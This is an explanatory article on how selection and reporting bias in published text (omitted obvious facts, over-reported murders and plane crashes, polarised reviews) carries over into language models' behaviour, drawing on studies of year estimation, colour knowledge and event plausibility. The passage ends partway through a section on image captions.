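# Bias in Language Models from the Selection of Published Text

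## How can a gap in what people write change what a model does?

A language model, the core of a chatbot like ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that learns to continue text. It learns from a corpus, a very large body of text. People wrote most of this text for other people and chose to publish it, and the model's developers then chose which published text to collect. Both choices leave things out. Writers skip what their readers already know, scientists seldom publish experiments that failed, and developers discard pages that look like junk. Some of the odd things models do may come from gaps like these, or from subjects that people write about disproportionately often. Other oddities come from how developers train the model, and the two kinds can look the same in a model's behavior.

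*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, which has also released their training text. That text ran to December 2023, but when the models completed openings such as "The year is", the years they gave averaged between 2011 and 2016, depending on the model's size and stage of training.

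One explanation is that the training text mentions recent years less often than some earlier ones. The researchers counted the phrase "In [year]" for every year from 1900 to 2100 and found that the counts peaked at 2008 in the text of the first training stage and at 2010 in the second, probably because people keep writing about a year long after it ends. A corpus gathered in 2023 includes fifteen years of writing that looks back on 2008 and hardly any that looks back on 2022. A model that follows these counts will name a year in the past. The match is only approximate, since the models' averages were one to eight years later than the peaks.

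The other explanation is that nobody had yet trained these models to answer questions. They continued documents, and a story that opens with "The year is" can be set in any year. After further training on example conversations, both models settled on 2023. Finished chatbots can still get the year wrong. In November 2025, Google's new model Gemini 3 repeatedly gave the year as 2024, the last year in its training text, in a conversation with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, as Storyboard18 reported in *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025).

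### How a model learns from text

Training has two main phases. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model receives a passage from the corpus and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that did come next and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable. This process repeats for each token in the corpus.

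The score that the algorithm lowers is the cross-entropy loss. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token: 1 bit if the probability was one half, 3 bits if it was one eighth. The average over the text is

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x),

where p(x) is how often x comes up in the text and q(x) is the probability the model gives it. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) explains this quantity as the average number of bits it takes to encode samples of p with a code made for q. The code is shortest when it fits its material, so the loss is lowest when q equals p, and any departure costs extra bits. A perfect learner therefore ends up with the proportions of the text. Real models are not perfect learners, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that base models, meaning models that have been through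 pretraining only, are often well calibrated: their probabilities match how often they turn out right. The paper derives this from the loss itself, and adds that later training can undo it.

Nothing in the formula refers to the world. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) uses Wikipedia as its example. Wikipedia has more articles about men than people's careers and publications would predict, so a model trained on Wikipedia will write text that is more gender-biased than the world.

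A base model does little but continue text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Usually the model first trains on examples of good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. It then trains on pairs of answers, and an algorithm raises the probability of the one marked as better. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a reward signal scores them, and high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. The score can come from human raters, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right. *Represented but misread* (2026) shows that the stages vary among several open models. Apertus 1.5 goes through reinforcement learning before training on preference pairs, and one version of OLMo 3 skips supervised fine-tuning. The post-training datasets are small compared with a pretraining corpus. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) followed the OLMo 3 recipe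 with 2.1 million examples and 150,000 pairs.

### From the world to the corpus

An event has to pass through several steps before a model can train on text about it. Somebody has to notice the event and write it down, the writer or an editor has to publish the account, and it has to get online in a form that a crawler can reach. A developer then has to collect the page, filters have to let it through, and the developer decides how much weight it gets by repeating some sources and thinning out others. Every step loses some material, and the losses are not random. Language affects what gets through, for example. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) reports that English made up 42.08% of the content in a late-2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which many developers start. Russian was next at 6.48%.

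Astronomers have the same trouble with star catalogues, which miss many of the faint stars, and their tool for it carries over to text. A selection function gives the probability that an object with certain properties gets into the catalogue. As Rix, Hogg and colleagues (2021), in *Selection Functions in Astronomical Data Modeling*, set out, the catalogue one should expect is the true density of objects times the selection function, and where objects have to pass several steps, the factors of the steps multiply. For a corpus this gives

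share of x in the text ∝ s(x) × share of x in the world,

where s(x) is the selection function and the sign ∝ means "in proportion to"; dividing by the total makes the shares add up to one.

Mild preferences grow into large ones because the factors multiply. If each of the seven steps listed above, from the event to the finished corpus, favours one kind of event over another by a factor of 1.5, the corpus favours it by 1.5⁷, or about 17. The last step also stretches the definition of s(x) slightly, because a page that the developer repeats four times counts four times, so s(x) can exceed one. Rix and colleagues allow for the same thing in astronomy, where a single object occasionally has several entries.

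Reporting bias is the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. The stock example is the colour of bananas, which people leave out because yellow is typical. Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015) encountered this in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, when they wanted to train image classifiers on captions. Some captions gave the colour of a yellow Vespa but not of the bananas in a shop display.

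Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of bananas are yellow and 5% green, and that writers who bring up a banana give its colour 1% of the time if it is yellow and 30% of the time if it is green. For 10,000 bananas in print that makes:

| Colour | Bananas | How often writers give the colour | Colour mentions | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 9,500 | 1% | 95 | 39% |
| Green | 500 | 30% | 150 | 61% |

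All 245 mentions are true, but 61% of them are of green bananas, which make up only 5% of the bananas. The rates at which writers mention the two colours affect this share only through their ratio. If writers mentioned both colours a tenth as often, green would still have 61%. Here the ratio is 30 to 1, and someone who knew that could correct for it and recover the true 5%. This correction would not work if writers never mentioned yellow, because there would be no yellow mentions to scale up.

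A model trained on these sentences has a loss of about 0.96 bits per mention if it gives green a probability of 61% wherever a writer is about to name a banana's colour, and about 2.7 bits if it gives green the true figure of 5%. Pretraining works by reducing this loss, so when it is working correctly it moves the model away from the true figure.

### Why more text of the same kind does not help

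A larger corpus reduces sampling error, the error that comes from having seen few cases. With 245 colour mentions, chance alone would typically put the measured share of green off by about 3 percentage points, and with 245 million, by about 0.003 points. But the measured share would still be 61%, which is 56 points too high.

Survey researchers met this during the Covid-19 pandemic. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys with the official count of first doses. The largest drew about 250,000 responses a week from Facebook users and by May 2021 was 17 percentage points too high. A careful panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points. In April the Facebook survey had been no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people would have been. The researchers split the error into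 three factors:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ.

Here N is the size of the population, n the number of responses and σ the spread of the answers. The first factor, ρ, is the correlation between a person's answer and the chance that the survey records it. Collecting more responses in the same way does not lower this correlation. The second factor gets close to zero only when the sample includes nearly the whole population. Collecting more text cannot bring a corpus close to the whole population, because nobody wrote down the colour of most bananas.

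The comparison with surveys understates what a language model can learn, because a model trains on many kinds of text, while a survey estimate uses only the answers to one question. A picture book may state that bananas are yellow, and a recipe may say to wait until the green has gone. Such passages can make up for what ordinary mentions leave out, if they exist and the model connects them with the question. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) found some evidence that larger models do this for typical colours.

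People write "In 1960 there was" and "In 2050 there will", so the tense of the verb shows when they were writing. Van Adrichem and colleagues looked for the first year after which a model gives present and future verbs a higher probability than past ones. Across 13 base models, this year missed the end of the training text by ten months on average. An earlier method from *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), which tests a model on successive versions of the same sources, missed by 2.7 years on the same models. The OLMo 2 models had learned the date from the tenses of a very large number of verbs, but they still completed "The year is" with a year in the early or middle 2010s. That weakens the case for a simple gap in the record, because the text contained the information and the prompt did not bring it out.

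Sometimes a different kind of data can help correct for what people leave out. Misra and colleagues split their image classifier into two parts, one for whether an object is in the picture and one for whether people would mention it, and trained both with captions as the only labels. On 73 kinds of object, average precision at detecting what was in the picture rose from 63.7% to 66.8%, compared with 76.3% for a classifier with access to the full labels. This method relied on the photographs, which a model trained on text alone does not have.

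### What counts as text and what as procedure

The finished corpus is the most useful place to draw the line between the text and the training procedure. The text includes everything that decides which passages appear in pretraining and how often: what people wrote, what they published, and what developers collected, discarded or repeated. Filters belong here too because, although developers set the rules, filters work by changing the selection function. The procedure is what developers then do with the model, including the prediction objective, the fine-tuning and the reward signal.

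How to correct a bias depends on whether it comes from the training procedure or the text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), a study of how four models describe the world's writing systems, argues that a better training procedure can correct a bias the procedure caused, while a bias shared by four separately built models comes from the written record and requires new text. The first claim is sound, but the second is hasty because developers also share much of their training procedure, starting with next-word prediction, so a shared bias could come from training too.

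It is also risky to assume that a model learned a behaviour from human writing because people behave in a similar way. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 10, the model in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) picked 7 in 97% of calls. People favour 7 as well. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) cites studies in which 28.4% of respondents chose it when asked for a digit. But Ansari computed the exact probabilities for 15 pairs of base and post-trained models, and in every pair the base model was closer to an even spread. One small Gemma 3 model had no particular preference for 17 among the numbers from 1 to 30 before post-training, and afterwards gave it nearly all the probability.

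Models' use of the em dash, often treated as a sign of machine writing, seems to come from both the training text and post-training. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and none in the post-trained version, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced 10.62. Essays by human writers averaged 3.23. Freeburg argues that the text creates a slight tendency, which post-training then amplifies or removes. The Llama results support removal, but amplification is harder to establish because the study had no base version of GPT-4.1 for comparison.

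The examples and ratings that developers gather for post-training are a borderline case. They are data, and they can have their own gaps and excesses. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) lists the pretraining text, the fine-tuning data and human feedback as separate possible causes of ChatGPT's overuse of certain words. But the examples and ratings fit better with the training procedure than with published text, because developers assemble them for training, not for readers, and can replace them, which they cannot do with thirty years of the web.

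Van Adrichem and colleagues then tested how much the years in the fine-tuning examples matter by retraining the smaller OLMo 2 model on altered versions of those examples. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which removed all the years, the model answered 2021 on every prompt that produced a year, whereas the base model's answers had varied widely. When they instead moved all the years forward by 200, it answered 2223. Instruction fine-tuning made the answers agree, and the years in the examples largely determined which year the model gave.

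Developers have since made pretraining and fine-tuning harder to separate. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a midtraining stage, a late part of pretraining that uses a smaller, chosen set of texts. The set holds 100 billion tokens, including about 1.1 billion from examples originally made for fine-tuning. It also includes mathematics and reasoning that models wrote. A base model trained on such a mix has already been trained on assistant-style answers, so odd behaviour in a base model no longer proves that published text caused it.

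## What do people leave out of what they write?

Before large language models, some researchers tried to give computers common sense by having programs collect it from text. The programs relied on the assumption that the more often people write something, the more likely it is to be true or typical. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) checked that assumption against facts we already know. Nearly everyone has a spleen and everyone breathes, so if text seldom mentions either, the reason must be how people write.

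They used two sets of counts. One came from Google's tables of short word sequences in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. The other came from KNEXT, a program that parses sentences and turns them into general claims such as "A person may have eyes". KNEXT had collected 73 million different claims from newswire, books, Wikipedia and blogs. For body parts, Gordon and Van Durme counted phrases like "my spleen" and "her eyes", and for events they counted verbs and short phrases. These are some of the web counts:

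| More frequent in text | Count | Less frequent in text | Count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eyes | 18,455,030 | spleen | 47,216 | 391 |
| was late | 368,922 | was on time | 23,997 | 15 |
| won the race | 66,011 | lost the race | 10,430 | 6.3 |
| murdered | 2,843,529 | breathed | 725,034 | 3.9 |
| won the Academy Award | 15,098 | nominated for the Academy Award | 4,551 | 3.3 |

Most races have at least as many losers as winners, and every Oscar winner was a nominee first, so winners should not outnumber losers or nominees, as they do in these ratios.

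The exact ratio of "murdered" to "breathed" means little because it depends on the method of counting. "Murdered" also occurs in phrases like "the murdered man", while the count for "breathed" misses "breathing" and "breathes". In KNEXT's claims the order is reversed, with 16,890 for murder and 41,215 for breathing, partly because KNEXT discards any claim about murder that lacks a victim. But a person takes roughly 20,000 breaths a day, and no way of counting would bring the text close to the real ratio of breaths to murders.

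Crashes make a better test because official figures exist for the real rates. Gordon and Van Durme set US transport statistics for 2006 beside the web counts. The last column divides the mentions by the crashes:

| Vehicle | Miles travelled per crash | Crashes | Mentions in text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 387,562 | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 122,209 | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
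| Plane | 79,746,988 | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The mentions include fictional crashes and crashes from other years and countries, so a figure in the last column means little by itself. The rows can still be compared if the mix of crashes was roughly similar elsewhere. On that assumption, a plane crash had about 2,700 times as many mentions as a motorcycle crash, which is an estimate of how much the selection function favours plane crashes.

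A high count did little to show that a claim from KNEXT was reliable. Gordon and Van Durme describe an earlier evaluation of 480 claims, in which people judged claims that KNEXT had extracted two or more times to be more acceptable than those it had extracted only once. Beyond two, further extractions made almost no difference.

### Why the obvious goes unwritten

Gordon and Van Durme trace much of this to a principle from the philosophy of language. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) argued that people in conversation cooperate and expect each other to follow certain maxims. One of these, the maxim of quantity, is to give as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires and no more. Grice compares this to helping someone mend a car. If they need four screws, they expect you to hand them four, not two or six.

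How much a sentence tells a reader depends on what the reader already expects. This can be measured with the same logarithm used to calculate a model's loss. For a reader who believes that 95% of bananas are yellow and the rest are green, the word "yellow" carries 0.07 bits of information and the word "green" carries 4.3. Grice's maxim implies that writers will leave out whatever their readers can fill in, including facts that everyone knows and facts that follow from something already on the page. People who write that they paid for a book don't usually add that they then owned it, but people who write that they crashed a car do add that it was a write-off, because the damage might have been slight.

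Grice had doubts about the second half of the maxim, since too much information might only waste time, and a separate maxim, to be relevant, might already rule it out. But he also saw that surplus information can mislead, because listeners look for a reason the speaker included it. In his example, someone asks how a friend is getting on in a new job at a bank and hears that the friend likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". This is true of nearly everyone who works in a bank, so mentioning it suggests that the friend might steal. Similarly, writing "a yellow banana" suggests that another colour was available, so even a writer with unlimited space has a reason to leave the colour out.

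If people leave things out because their audience knows them, they should state the obvious more often to an audience that knows less. *Language selectively encodes atypical features of the world* offers some evidence for this from speech. The researchers collected nearly 5,000 adjective-noun pairs from conversations and had people rate how typical each was. Adults talking to adults, parents talking to children and the children themselves all used adjectives mostly for unusual features, such as a carrot being purple rather than orange. Parents of very young children mentioned typical features slightly more often than parents of older children did. Grice's account predicts this difference, but it is small, and most published text is for readers who already know the typical features of common things. In writing, too, "yellow banana" is a less likely word pair than "green banana", as *Scale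 Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) notes.

Informativeness explains only part of what people leave out. Hardly anybody would report a scratch on someone's left arm, even though it is unusual and readers could not have guessed it. Gordon and Van Durme therefore add that people write about what they value or find interesting. A report on a forest fire will give the number of homes destroyed even if readers expected heavy losses, but it will probably not mention what happened to the chipmunks. What counts as interesting varies with the kind of text. Sports pages over-report matches, and other publications over-report other subjects.

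Some knowledge is so basic that people rarely need to state it, such as that a solid object cannot be in two places at once or that people cannot walk through walls. Children learn such things from physical experience, in some cases before they can talk.

Text still contains traces of what people do not say outright. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day. Gordon and Van Durme recommend looking for such sentences, since they may give a better picture of normal life than direct statements do. But using them does not remove the bias, because even in phrases that merely identify something, "plane that crashed" is far more common than "plane that landed".

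### Causes of death in the news

News reports are useful for measuring the gap because US authorities record a main cause for every death. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared 15 causes, which together accounted for 76% of US deaths in 2023, with that year's articles in the New York Times, in the Washington Post and on the Fox News website. The researchers counted an article only if it used a cause's keywords more than once, to exclude passing mentions.

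Heart disease and cancer made up 56% of the deaths and got 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism got more than half of the coverage. In the New York Times, homicide's share of the coverage was 43 times its share of the deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people in the US that year, the ratio was over 18,000. The three outlets differed little despite their different politics, and a check on more than 200 US news sources gave similar results.

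The ratio for terrorism probably overstates the gap. In the study's method notes, Acisu (2025) lists "hostage" and "extremism" among the keywords and says that articles about terrorism in conflicts count, but the deaths include only those in the United States. The search was also broad for diseases, since an article on the price of insulin could count as coverage of diabetes. Still, no plausible adjustment would close a gap this large.

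Calvin Isch's *Death in the news* examines newspaper coverage of 14 risks from 1999 to 2020. There was one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one for every three homicides, and 36 for every death from terrorism. Changes in the number of deaths accounted for only about 2% of the changes in coverage. This makes the bias harder to correct, because the factor by which newspapers over-report a risk changes from year to year.

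Our World in Data's explanation is close to Grice's. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so a headline about those deaths would be the same each morning. A murder has a new victim and story, and readers are more likely to click on it.

### Ordinary stays and extreme reviews

Online reviews tend to be very good or very bad. *The polarity of online reviews* (Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl, 2020) found this pattern on most of 25 platforms, using more than 280 million reviews. Customers might really have loved or hated what they bought, so the pattern alone does not show that anything is missing. Finding out requires the opinions of people who did not post.

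*Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions* (Karaman, 2021) uses such data from a group of more than 4,000 hotels. After their stay, guests could give a score from 1 to 10 in a private survey, and Karaman matched 389,789 survey takers to the public reviews on the group's website. The study defines the reporting bias for a given score as the chance that a guest with that score posts a review, divided by the average chance for all guests. This is the selection function, scaled so that 1 means fair representation.

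The hotels asked a random quarter of the survey takers to post a review. Among the guests they did not ask, those with a score of 4 or less made up 5% of the survey takers but 10% of the reviewers, a reporting bias of about 2. Very satisfied guests also posted more often than those in the middle, though the effect was weaker. The request had its largest effect on guests with middling experiences, and the public scores then came closer to the private ones. Many guests with nothing remarkable to report were therefore willing to write, but did not think of it or did not bother until somebody asked.

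Some reviewers also gave a different rating in public than in private. Guests who posted unprompted saw the hotel's average rating as they wrote. Of those whose private score was 2 out of 10, which corresponds to one star, 40% gave more than one star in public. Only 4% did so among guests with the same private score who came through the hotel's request and did not see the average. But these changes made the public ratings more representative, because they moved some of the extreme scores towards the middle.

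The private scores are an imperfect measure of guests' opinions, because they come only from members of the hotels' loyalty programme and only about 2% of guests invited to take the survey answered it. People with mild opinions may have skipped the survey too, in which case the true gap is larger than Karaman's figures show.

### Which traits writers mention

Writers describe people in the same selective way. They write "a man with one leg" but don't mention that other men have two. In Google's web text, brown hair has 594,997 mentions and red hair has 382,989, a ratio of about three to two, although red hair is far rarer than that. Brown hair still gets more mentions because people like to know a stranger's hair colour, even when it is ordinary.

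Gordon and Van Durme also describe a rule that researchers at Oregon State University used to learn from incomplete text. When one fact about a person makes another likely, writers tend to leave out the second if it is true and to say so if it is false. Readers will assume that a Canadian was born in Canada, so writers have more reason to give a birthplace when the person was born elsewhere, as in "an Egyptian-born Canadian". Anyone who counted the birthplaces that writers give for Canadians would overestimate how many were born abroad.

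Writers tend to leave out what they consider normal, which need not be what is most common. "Woman novelist" is a familiar phrase and "man novelist" hardly exists, although women write many novels. Gordon and Van Durme did not count phrases of this kind, so applying their account to sex or race is an inference, but the mechanism is the same. If the inference holds, writers mention the sex or race of people who depart from their norm and call everyone else simply a novelist or a surgeon. The norm also varies between writers. A newspaper in Cairo has less reason than one in Toronto to call somebody Egyptian, so how a corpus describes people depends on where its writers live and whom they write for.

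### Omission, over-reporting and falsehood

Three faults in text are easy to confuse. People leave true things unsaid, such as that they breathe and have spleens. They report rare events, such as murders and plane crashes, too often, and they write things that are false.

Omission and over-reporting can look alike in a table of each topic's share of the text, because when one topic takes up a larger share, the others take up less. They need different corrections. Mortality statistics are enough to correct for over-reported homicides, but rescaling cannot restore what nobody wrote down, as with the bananas. The missing information has to come from indirect hints or from outside the text.

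Counting how often a claim appears sometimes helps to identify falsehoods. KNEXT extracted the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun 327 times and the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth 126 times, so going by the majority gives the right answer. The wrong version may have come from inaccurate or fantastical books, or from sentences that KNEXT misread. This method fails when people repeat a false claim more often than they deny it. Gordon and Van Durme mention the story that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, which does not become more reliable with repetition. Copying adds to the problem, since the same song lyrics may appear on thousands of pages.

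Removing every false sentence would not fix the other two faults. Plane crashes would still come up more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, because the reports are mostly true. Even a database of true facts can lead to a false conclusion if the selection is lopsided. Cyc, a hand-written database of common-sense knowledge, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, explained that all the people from earlier times in its records were famous.

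## Do models inherit these omissions, and does size cure them?

A model that predicts text well should reproduce the proportions of that text, so it should overstate how often people are murdered and understate how often they breathe. But a model also combines what it has learned from many passages, so it might pick up facts that hardly anyone states outright. Shwartz and Choi looked for both effects in BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, leading models at the time, in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (2020). GPT-2 continues text as a chatbot does, while BERT and RoBERTa fill in a blank anywhere in a sentence.

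The researchers gave the models openings such as "The person is" and recorded how strongly each model favoured each verb. They compared these scores with how often the same actions happen in an American's lifetime, which they worked out from published statistics, and with Google's counts of web phrases. Each column of the table gives an action's share of the total for all the actions they looked at:

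| Action | Real life | Web text | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 53% | 9.2% | 0.87% |
| Breathing | 24% | 0.35% | 0.81% |
| Being arrested | 1 in 86 billion | 5.1% | 9.9% |
| Being murdered | 1 in 625 billion | 3.0% | 7.9% |

RoBERTa gave breathing more than twice its share of the web text, which is slightly closer to its real frequency. But it also more than doubled the share of murder, which was already far too high, and it gave thinking much too little. Shwartz and Choi compared the whole lists using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the part of the cross-entropy that comes from using the wrong proportions, which is zero for a perfect match. The web counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 3.77, so all three models were further from real life than a simple count of phrases.

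Shwartz and Choi concluded that models amplify the bias in their training text. Their figures are better evidence that models inherit bias than that they amplify it, because the web counts dated from 2006 and did not come from the text these models trained on. Shwartz and Choi suggest that BERT overestimates how often people die because it trained on Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people. Even a perfect predictor of human writing would do badly on this test. It would give "The person is breathing" a low score, because people who write that are probably describing an emergency.

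The models did no better at predicting what happens next. After "The man turned on the faucet", the largest GPT-2 wrote about water in two of three runs and about the man's blood spraying everywhere in the third. When choosing between two possible causes or effects of an everyday event, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 55% for always picking the more common answer.

Shwartz and Choi also tried sentences of the kind Gordon and Van Durme had recommended, in which a writer signals that something unexpected happened. If "she found a bug in her cereal, but surprisingly she did not lose her appetite" sounds natural, then losing one's appetite must be the normal result. Adding such sentences lowered the accuracy of four of the five models, because the word "not" had too little effect on their scores. The models gave a high plausibility score to a sentence in which a cook ran out of onions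 and yet, for some reason, the cook's eyes did not water, because onions and watering eyes go together in text.

### Unlikely events and impossible ones

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, asked the simpler question of whether a model gives a plausible sentence a higher probability than an implausible one made of the same words. Some pairs contrasted a possible event with an impossible one ("The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher"). Others contrasted a likely event with an unlikely one ("The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny").

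Five models got between 93% and 98% of the impossible pairs right, close to people's 100%. On the unlikely pairs, the models got between 74% and 84% right, while people got 95%.

Reporting bias could produce this gap. The selection function multiplies an event's frequency in the world, so an event that never happens stays at zero outside fiction, however much it would interest writers. A boy tutoring his nanny is rare but possible, and writers have more reason to mention it than a nanny tutoring a boy. Kauf and colleagues offer this as one explanation, but testing it would require comparing the models' errors with how often the training text reports each event.

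Another explanation does not involve reporting bias. The subject of "bought" is nearly always a person or an organisation, so a model can reject the laptop as a buyer from the kinds of word that go with the verb. It can't use this method to choose between the nanny and the boy, since both can tutor. Kauf and colleagues found some support for this explanation. They trained a classifier to tell possible sentences from impossible ones using the models' internal activity, and it worked almost perfectly on new pairs of that kind but much less well on the unlikely pairs. People also find the unlikely pairs less clear-cut. On a scale from 0 to 1, their plausibility ratings for the two sentences in a pair differed by an average of 0.78 for the impossible pairs and 0.38 for the unlikely ones.

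Across seven models of the GPT-2 type, accuracy on the unlikely pairs rose steadily with the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), but the largest model, with 30 billion, was still less accurate than people.

The near-perfect scores on impossible events depended on the choice of sentences. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested 35 base models and found the same gap as Kauf and colleagues, then made the test harder. They compared "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", which is odd but possible, with the same sentence ending in "brake", which is impossible. On pairs like this, every model rated the impossible sentence as more likely at least half the time, and smaller models often did better than larger ones.

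Text is unlikely to report either of these events, so the models had no frequencies to use. They appear to have relied on brakes and cars being mentioned together. Michaelov and colleagues chose the sentences so that this association would conflict with what is possible, and models do better on other material. *Shades of Zero* (2025) compared impossible but conceivable events with events that people cannot conceive of. It found that language models distinguish the two, as people do, and that the probabilities models give to descriptions of events predict how likely people think the events are.

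### The colour of bananas, again

Colour is a cleaner test because the right answer is easy to establish. Shwartz and Choi also tested colours, but they scored models against answers taken from Wikipedia sentences, where the most common colour for a banana was green. A model that had learned this bias perfectly would therefore have received a perfect score.

In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) instead asked crowd workers to rate how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 colours. Every batch of 25 objects included spinach, and the researchers threw out any batch in which spinach was not rated mostly green.

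They then looked at how often a colour word stood directly before an object's name in Google Books. This happened in 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, 9.7% for objects with a few, such as apples, and 20.3% for objects that can be any colour, such as shirts. Writers give the colour most often when readers could not guess it, as Grice's maxim predicts.

The models' colour scores matched the Google Books counts more closely than they matched people's ratings. On average, the correlation was about 0.63 with the counts and between 0.40 and 0.43 with the ratings, depending on the group of objects. For objects with one typical colour, someone who always named the most frequent colour in Google Books would have been right 43.9% of the time. The best model, RoBERTa, was right 42.9% of the time, even though Paik and colleagues tried several phrasings for each object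 and kept the one that worked best for the model.

Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone naturally limits what a model can understand. Their title refers to a thought experiment about an octopus that knows the land only from people's messages. As evidence, they tested CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions. They trained a small add-on program on 311 objects to read colours from CLIP's internal representations. For new objects, the colours it read had a correlation of 0.64 with people's ratings, compared with 0.55 for RoBERTa.

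*Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) extended the tests to shape, material and size, and larger models did no better on these properties. But most of the models in these early studies had only a few hundred million parameters, so even the larger ones were small by later standards.

### What happened when the models grew

*Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* put the same 521 objects to much bigger models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. The prompt was "It is known that most bananas have the color", with each object in turn in place of bananas. Some runs gave the model five worked examples first. These are the percentages of correct answers for objects with one typical colour:

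| Model | Parameters (billions) | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.35 | 20.2 | 19.7 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 | 30.8 | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 39.9 | 53.5 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 71.2 | 82.3 |
| PaLM | 8 | 34.8 | 53.0 |
| PaLM | 62 | 44.4 | 73.2 |
| PaLM | 540 | 53.0 | 80.8 |

The largest models did almost twice as well as the counts from Google Books. Their true accuracy is probably higher, because only one of the ten PaLM errors the researchers examined was a clear mistake (red picnic baskets). The others came from ambiguous questions or the way the dataset was built. OpenAI never published the sizes of these GPT-3 versions, so the sizes given are outside estimates, but the order from smallest to largest is not in doubt.

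The worked examples also raised the largest PaLM model's score from 53% to 81%, even though they contained no information about bananas or carrots. Much of the knowledge was therefore already in the model, and the bare prompt did not bring it out. Similarly, the OLMo 2 models' verb tenses reflected the date, but the models still completed "The year is" with a year in the past.

The study suggests, but does not test, two ways a model could learn that bananas are yellow from text that mostly mentions green ones. Larger models may use longer passages, in which the typical colour appears some distance from the object's name. They may also have learned how words like "most" change the meaning of a sentence.

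The prediction objective makes this plausible because it rewards a model for matching the text in each context separately. The invented example in the first section had 95 ordinary mentions of yellow bananas and 150 of green ones. Suppose the text also includes five sentences saying that most bananas are yellow. A model that ignores context gives green a probability of 60% everywhere. A model that distinguishes the contexts achieves a lower loss by giving green 61% when a writer is about to describe a particular banana, and yellow nearly 100% after "most bananas are", because nobody writes that most bananas are green. But distinguishing the contexts takes capacity, and small models may not have enough. When the researchers gave RoBERTa a sentence beginning "It is commonly known that most bananas have the color", it ranked green first.

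If this account is right, making a model larger removes only part of the bias. A large model can correctly answer a direct question about bananas and still put too many green ones in its stories, because human-written stories do the same. The correlations are consistent with this. From the smallest PaLM model to the largest, the correlation with people's colour ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.66, while the correlation with the Google Books counts fell only from 0.62 to 0.60.

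The difference between asking and describing also complicates tests for social bias. A common test changes the group in a sentence, such as from "a Black man" to "a white man", and checks whether the model's judgement of the sentence changes. But writers who treat white people as the norm seldom write "a white man" unless race is the subject, so a model may associate the phrase with articles about crime or discrimination. It could then rate the sentence more negatively because the wording is unusual, and the test would understate the model's bias against Black people or even show the opposite bias. Adding a version that says only "a man" would help, since such writers normally describe a white man that way.

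### Four things that captions leave out

Vision-language models, which train on images paired with text, can see the colour of a banana even if the caption doesn't give it. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* therefore sets colour aside and looks at four skills that pictures do not supply so easily. People seldom write the captions that would teach them, for reasons that go back to Grice:

- **Spatial relations.** Someone who sees a cat beside a dog will write "a cat and a dog". "A cat left of a dog" suggests that the position matters, and it is unclear whose left is meant.
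- **Counting.** "A group of cats" is less work than counting six, and few readers want the exact number.
- **Negation.** Nobody who captions a photograph of a cat and a dog adds that there are no parrots.
- **Temporal relations.** A caption of a boy throwing a ball will not add that the ball comes down afterwards.

To see how rare such captions are, the researchers searched LAION, a set of about two billion images and captions from the web, for keywords such as "left of", "before", "not" and the numbers from two to ten. Some keywords have other meanings, as in "jeans under $25", so they read 100 matching captions for each skill and scaled the counts down to exclude false matches. Spatial relations appeared in about 0.1% of all captions, compared with 3.2% for the word "black".

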